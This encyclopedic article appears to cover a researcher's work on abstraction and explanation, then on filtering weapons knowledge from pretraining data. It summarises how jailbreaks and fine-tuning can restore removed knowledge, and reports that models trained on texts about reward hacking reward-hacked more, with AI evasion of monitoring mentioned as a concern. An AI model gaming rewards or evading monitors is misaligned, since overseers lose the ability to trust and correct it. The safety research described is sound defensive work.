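A birdwatcher may talk about goldfinches and sparrows with other experts but say only "the yellow bird" to a small child. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) applied this idea of adjusting the level of detail to fine-tuning. They trained an image classifier, saved copies of it as they gradually lowered the complexity of its representations, and let a person choose the copy best suited to a new task.

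For this they modified VQ-VIB. The new version maps an input to a fixed point and picks a token at random, with nearer tokens more likely, using the same formula that the concept subspace network uses to assign a class. Training penalises uncertainty over which token to pick, and as the penalty grows, fewer tokens remain in use. On a set of clothing photographs, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses eventually merged into one.

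The first test was to sort the clothes into tops, shoes and other items after seeing one labelled example of each. The new method reached about 70% accuracy at its best complexity level. The original VQ-VIB peaked at 55%, and the β-VAE, a standard method with continuous representations, at 40%. Answering "top" every time would also score about 40%, because tops make up four of the ten original categories. Accuracy rose as the representations became simpler, then fell once they no longer separated items that belonged in different groups. The new method did better with one example per group than the β-VAE did with 50.

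Results were similar for larger sets of images. With one example each of living and non-living things, the new method reached 70% and the β-VAE barely exceeded the 50% expected from guessing. In a set of 1,010 species, the simplest useful representation had only two tokens, which roughly separated plants from animals. But with enough labelled examples, the β-VAE overtook the new method. Software could also choose a good copy when there were many examples, but it was unreliable with five or fewer per class, which is where a person's judgement is most useful.

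To see whether people can make this choice, Peng and colleagues recruited 80 participants in four groups of 20. Each participant chose which of four saved copies best fitted the grouping into tops, shoes and other. Of the 20 who saw pictures of the new method's prototypes, 11 (55%) chose the best copy, compared with two (10%) of those who saw only its reconstruction errors. The error figures were misleading because the copy with the lowest error was too detailed for the task. Participants who saw prototypes from the original VQ-VIB did no better than chance. The result favours the pictures, but the groups were small, and nine of the 20 people who saw the new method's prototypes still chose wrongly.

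### Understanding and workload

A more detailed explanation can be more accurate but also more tiring. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023), Sanneman, Tucker and Shah tested whether the information bottleneck could describe this trade-off. The explanations they studied were of reward functions, which assign a value to each situation an agent might be in and so determine what it should do.

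In one task, each square of a five-by-five grid had a value between -1 and 1. The explanation was a coloured map that divided the squares into one to eight groups. Its complexity was the number of bits it conveyed about a square's position, and its distortion was the error in predicting a square's value from its group. Distortion normally falls as complexity rises, so, to separate their effects, the researchers added maps that grouped the squares by something irrelevant, such as their column. These maps were as complex as the useful ones but had more distortion.

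Participants ranked features by value and drew the best path they could find. They also rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index. A second task replaced the squares with colours whose value depended on how much blue they contained. After exclusions, each task had 45 participants, who each saw two explanations. The table gives rank correlations, with "n.s." meaning not statistically significant.

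| Reward function | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and quality of path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, values change gradually | -0.97 | -0.63 | 0.23 (n.s.) |
| Grid, random values | -0.83 | -0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, values change gradually | -0.47 | n.s. | 0.24 (n.s.) |
| Colours, values jump | -0.40 | n.s. | 0.18 (n.s.) |

The link between distortion and ranking held in every case, but the link between complexity and workload was weaker and was significant in only one of the four. The workload link was significant for both tasks once Sanneman and colleagues combined the two reward functions in each task and allowed for differences between individuals. They suggested that the path results did not hold for colours because some people guessed a good path, and because the explanation appeared separately from the grid in which participants had to plan.

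If these relationships hold more widely, a designer could set a limit on workload and find the most accurate explanation within it. But the method requires the true reward function, and exact solutions are slow to compute for larger problems. Sanneman and colleagues hoped to extend the method to robots and large language models but did not test it on either.

### From colour chips to photographs

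Most of these experiments used a few landmarks, colours or kinds of clothing, and an agent's message was usually a single token, so they provide little evidence about grammar or extended conversation. In the 2022 colour experiments, the agents communicated only with each other. In 2024, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, again including Levy and Zaslavsky, extended VQ-VIB to a richer domain in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*. They used 25,000 photographs in which English speakers had named an object, with about 36 names for each.

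The agents never saw these names. They played a game in which the speaker indicated one of two objects in the same photograph, such as a batter and another baseball player. Afterwards the researchers showed the speaker single objects and measured how far its vocabulary differed from the English names, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Of 270 pairs of agents with different weights, the best match scored 0.55 and had a vocabulary about the same size as the English one. Agents trained on utility alone scored 0.84. Those trained on informativeness alone scored 0.60, but used over 1,600 more words than the English vocabulary contained.

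The best match to English had weights of 0.98 for informativeness, 0.015 for complexity and 0.005 for utility. These weights multiply quantities on different scales, so their sizes do not directly show how much each quantity matters. The researchers chose the weights because they fitted English best, and have not tested them on another language. The match was only partial, with a score of 0.55, though it was closer, at 0.45, for objects typical of their category. The agents closest to English identified the right object 72% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained only on utility.

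Other researchers have reached related conclusions about discrete signals. In experiments for the July 2023 thesis *Emergent Communication and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Teams*, Seth Karten found that people learned to work best with agents that used discrete tokens. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) combines the same two techniques as VQ-VIB for robots that can exchange only limited data.

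### The doctoral thesis

None of the sources gives the title, committee or completion date of Tucker's doctoral thesis. Tucker's résumé of about 2020 lists the doctorate as in progress. Two 2024 papers, one by Sanneman and colleagues and one by Gualdoni and colleagues, list Tucker at MIT, but this may only reflect where Tucker did the work.

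## Safety research at Anthropic: filtering weapons knowledge from training data, 2025 to 2026

The earliest known evidence of Tucker's work at Anthropic is the company's post on pretraining data filtering, published on 19 August 2025, which lists Tucker second of eleven authors. The post gives no affiliations, but Tucker was probably on the staff by then, because the eleven write about "our models" and a later post on the same blog identifies its outside authors.

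Tucker's start date, job title and team at Anthropic do not seem to be public, and Tucker does not seem to have publicly explained the move. Tucker's home page and résumé date from the doctorate and do not mention Anthropic.

As of December 2026, no later Anthropic paper, system card or talk is known to name Tucker. Tucker is not an author of *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), on misaligned behaviour in AI agents, or of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), which continues the research on removing dangerous knowledge. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists titles without authors, so Tucker may have contributed to other posts.

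### Removing knowledge before training

At MIT, Tucker had mostly studied how networks represent what they learn. The Anthropic project was about choosing their training data, out of concern that a language model could help someone with a basic technical background build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers that block them. But the model still has the knowledge, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the safeguards) may get the model to reveal it.

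Another option is unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Some methods train the model to become worse at predicting dangerous text. Others look for the part of the network that stores the knowledge and alter it. Chen and colleagues cited earlier studies in which people could still recover the knowledge after unlearning, or in which unlearning damaged useful abilities. In 2026, Roland's team applied an unlearning method called MaxEnt and then fine-tuned the model on the removed subject. Its performance on that subject returned almost to the level of a model that had not undergone unlearning.

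Filtering avoids the problem by keeping the material out of training. The method has three steps:

1. A classifier gives every document in the pretraining data a score for harmfulness.
2. The researchers drop each document that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text.
3. They train one model from scratch on the filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare the two.

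The researchers trained both models in a pair on the same number of examples, drawing the filtered set from a larger pool to replace the documents they removed. Otherwise, the filtered model could have scored lower because it had less data rather than because it lacked the dangerous material.

### Choosing a classifier

The team tried six ways to detect CBRN content. The method that needed the least compute searched for names on a prepared list. The methods that needed the most used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one of these, the team gave the model written rules about what counts as harmful and asked it to flag violations. Another method fine-tuned a much smaller language model on labelled examples. The "holdout loss" method used a model specialised in harmful text and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did.

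To compare the classifiers, the researchers needed documents already labelled harmful or harmless. They had none, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and a version without refusal training answered questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons. They then calculated each classifier's F1 score,

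$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and $R$ is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Sonnet with written rules scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94.

Running Sonnet on the whole pretraining set would have cost too much, so the team used the small model to scan it. They also tried flagging documents with the name list, which made no consistent difference, perhaps because the small model already caught most of those documents. Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, although Sonnet had ranked first among the classifiers. The resulting model did slightly better on the weapons test than one trained on unfiltered data.

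Chen's team suggested two reasons. Real pretraining documents differ from a chatbot's answers to exam questions, so a ranking based on one may not hold for the other. Harm may also be hard to define in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The order of the steps may matter too. If Sonnet checked only the documents that the small model had flagged, which seems likely given the cost of running it, it could only put documents back into the training data. That would explain a weaker filter but not a higher score than with no filter. The higher score may just be noise.

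The team chose the small model alone. They read samples of the documents it flagged and found that these contained the kind of material they wanted to remove. This checked for false alarms but didn't measure how much harmful text the filter missed.

### The size of the reduction

The weapons test was multiple choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. At the chosen threshold, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. That is a fall of only 2.9 points, but Chen's team measured it against guessing:

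$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

The filtered model's margin over chance was a third smaller than the original model's, which is the 33% reduction the team reported. If the error margins of 0.4 are independent standard errors, the reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

If a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + 0.25(1-k)$. Based on these scores, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. This estimate is rough because real models also have partial knowledge, but it shows how little the unfiltered model knew to begin with.

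At the same threshold, there was no significant drop in the harmless abilities tested, which were natural science, general knowledge, prose, code and mathematics. For prose and code, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The natural science questions were the hardest test for the filter, because chemistry and biology are closest to the material it removes, and results on them suffered most when the team filtered too aggressively. The mathematics results were noisy, with scores falling at some thresholds and rising at others.

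The experiment therefore shows that a filter can reduce one kind of knowledge more than related kinds, but not that filtering makes a capable model safe. Chen's team described the model only as medium-sized, and a model that scores this close to chance has little dangerous knowledge to remove. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of the practical help a weapon-maker would need. The 33% figure comes from one of several thresholds the team tried, so it may be somewhat favourable.

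The researchers left two further questions for future work, though another group had just tested both: how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning the model on harmful text, and how much by putting the information in the prompt.

### *Deep Ignorance* and open-weight models

EleutherAI carried out the *Deep Ignorance* study (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. EleutherAI releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and retrain. The developer of such a model can't block dangerous requests, and users can fine-tune it to stop refusing them. The knowledge it contains therefore matters more than it does for a model like Claude, which people can use only through Anthropic's systems.

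The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They filtered only for biological risk. They first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist terms, and these documents made up roughly a tenth of the data. In the simpler version, they dropped all the flagged documents. In the other, they used a small classifier to select which ones to drop. The filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

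The best filters brought accuracy on the biology part of the weapons test close to chance, with little or no loss of general knowledge. The researchers were surprised that removing a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This may partly explain why their effect was larger than Anthropic's, but the two projects also differed in subject, model and data, so they can't be compared directly.

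O'Brien and colleagues then tried to undo the filtering. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers on biological risk raised the filtered models' scores, but they stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. This was a demanding test because the papers came from the same source as the test questions. A rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to break down when it starts to process dangerous material, failed after a small amount of such fine-tuning. The existing safeguards even failed after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text, which had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues hoped filtering would be enough against attackers with little good data, though they didn't expect it to hold against one with an unlimited supply.

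The other result was less encouraging, because filtering removed facts but left the models able to use them when they were supplied. The team wrote new questions from summaries of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the summary, but with it they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A model that can search for the right paper may therefore recover much of the knowledge that filtering removed.

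This matters a lot for AI agents, which routinely search the web. It also suggests a general objection to filtering. A company has to stop its agents from misusing what they look up, and a safeguard that can do this should also stop them from misusing what they learned in training, so filtering would add little.

The objection fails for open-weight models, because nobody is monitoring them. It is stronger for models that run behind a company's own systems, but classifiers sometimes fail, and a model with less dangerous knowledge then reveals less. EleutherAI also saw an advantage in the result, because a company could keep sensitive information in a separate database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as biologists with a legitimate need.

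### Larger models and Anthropic's products

Researchers do not yet know whether filtering works on much larger models. A larger model might need a stricter filter because it learns more from each document the filter misses. It might also infer missing facts from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both as open questions.

The most direct evidence comes from Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio, who collaborated with Anthropic. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with and without virology data. For each filtered model, they measured the fraction of training the unfiltered model had completed when it predicted virology text equally well. Larger filtered models fell further behind, and fine-tuning them on virology made up less of the difference.

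This favours filtering, but the larger filtered models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. They were further behind the unfiltered models only because those had improved even more. Absolute ability is more relevant to someone worried about what a model can help with. Another limitation is that the team measured how well models predict text, which is not the same as how well they help with a practical task.

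Filtering also depends on good labels. When Roland's team removed the labels from half the data and treated the unlabelled part as harmless, filtering removed less knowledge than their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons for each sensitive subject and steers most of the learning about that subject into them. A developer can then delete the group for ordinary users and keep it for a trusted laboratory. With four groups, one training run can produce 16 versions of a model.

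An earlier project, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), tested a similar idea on models of up to 254 million parameters, with Spanish and Wikipedia's biology articles standing in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers expected the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to information supplied in the prompt.

*DETER* (2026) kept the filter and added "suppression", extra training that works against the unwanted subject while the model is still learning. In a model with 113 million parameters, the combination made the subject harder to restore and reduced general performance less than suppression alone did. The experiments used medical knowledge as a stand-in and models of up to about a billion parameters. The paper did not claim that the results extend to hazardous knowledge or larger models.

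There is little public information about whether Anthropic filters weapons knowledge from the training data for its released models. In its Transparency Hub summaries of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) mentions only "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure document for the EU market, mentions filtering illegal content but not weapons knowledge. These descriptions are too general to show whether Anthropic filters weapons knowledge.

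Any such filtering has not been enough on its own. The company treats all three 5.5 models as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it uses automated classifiers to detect and block requests for such help.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, published in July 2026, calls filtering "a blunt instrument", mainly because of its cost. Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a version for biosecurity laboratories would need a second training run. GRAM is meant to solve this, but Anthropic had not used it in any released model and was not sure it ever would. The company also noted that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including GRAM and filtering, can separate the two cleanly.

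### Filtering for misalignment

Weapons filtering is meant to stop people from misusing a model, but at the end of the 2025 post, Chen and colleagues suggested that filtering could also reduce the risk of a model pursuing aims its developers never intended. They proposed removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage or cheating on a training reward, as well as texts that encourage such behaviour.

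The proposal rests on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from its training data that the prompt doesn't mention. A model trained on documents about how AI systems evade monitoring might later apply what it learned without being asked. Removing those documents might make it both less able and less inclined to misbehave. Anthropic researchers had already found some evidence for the effect on inclination. In January 2025, they reported that training models on documents that only discussed reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) made them do it more.

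In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers tested a version of the proposal by filtering out discussion of AI misalignment. Adding artificial documents about AI systems that behave well improved behaviour more than filtering alone. Many of these documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. With filtering alone, a model sees few examples of an AI facing a serious choice, whether it chooses well or badly. The researchers still thought that filtering especially harmful examples might be necessary, and suggested combining the two approaches.

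Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also combined methods, though their target was harmful content in general. They filtered unsafe web text, rewrote some of it in a safer form, added examples of refusals and tagged unsafe passages. The success rate of attacks on their models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this result is for all the methods together and does not show how much the filter contributed.

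According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to limit harmful abilities more effectively when it targets a broad field than a narrower behaviour. Virology has its own vocabulary and literature, which a classifier can learn to recognise. Deception appears in novels, history and ordinary conversation, so removing a few research papers on it may leave a model with plenty of other examples. Removing those papers could also make the model less useful to people who study deception in AI systems.
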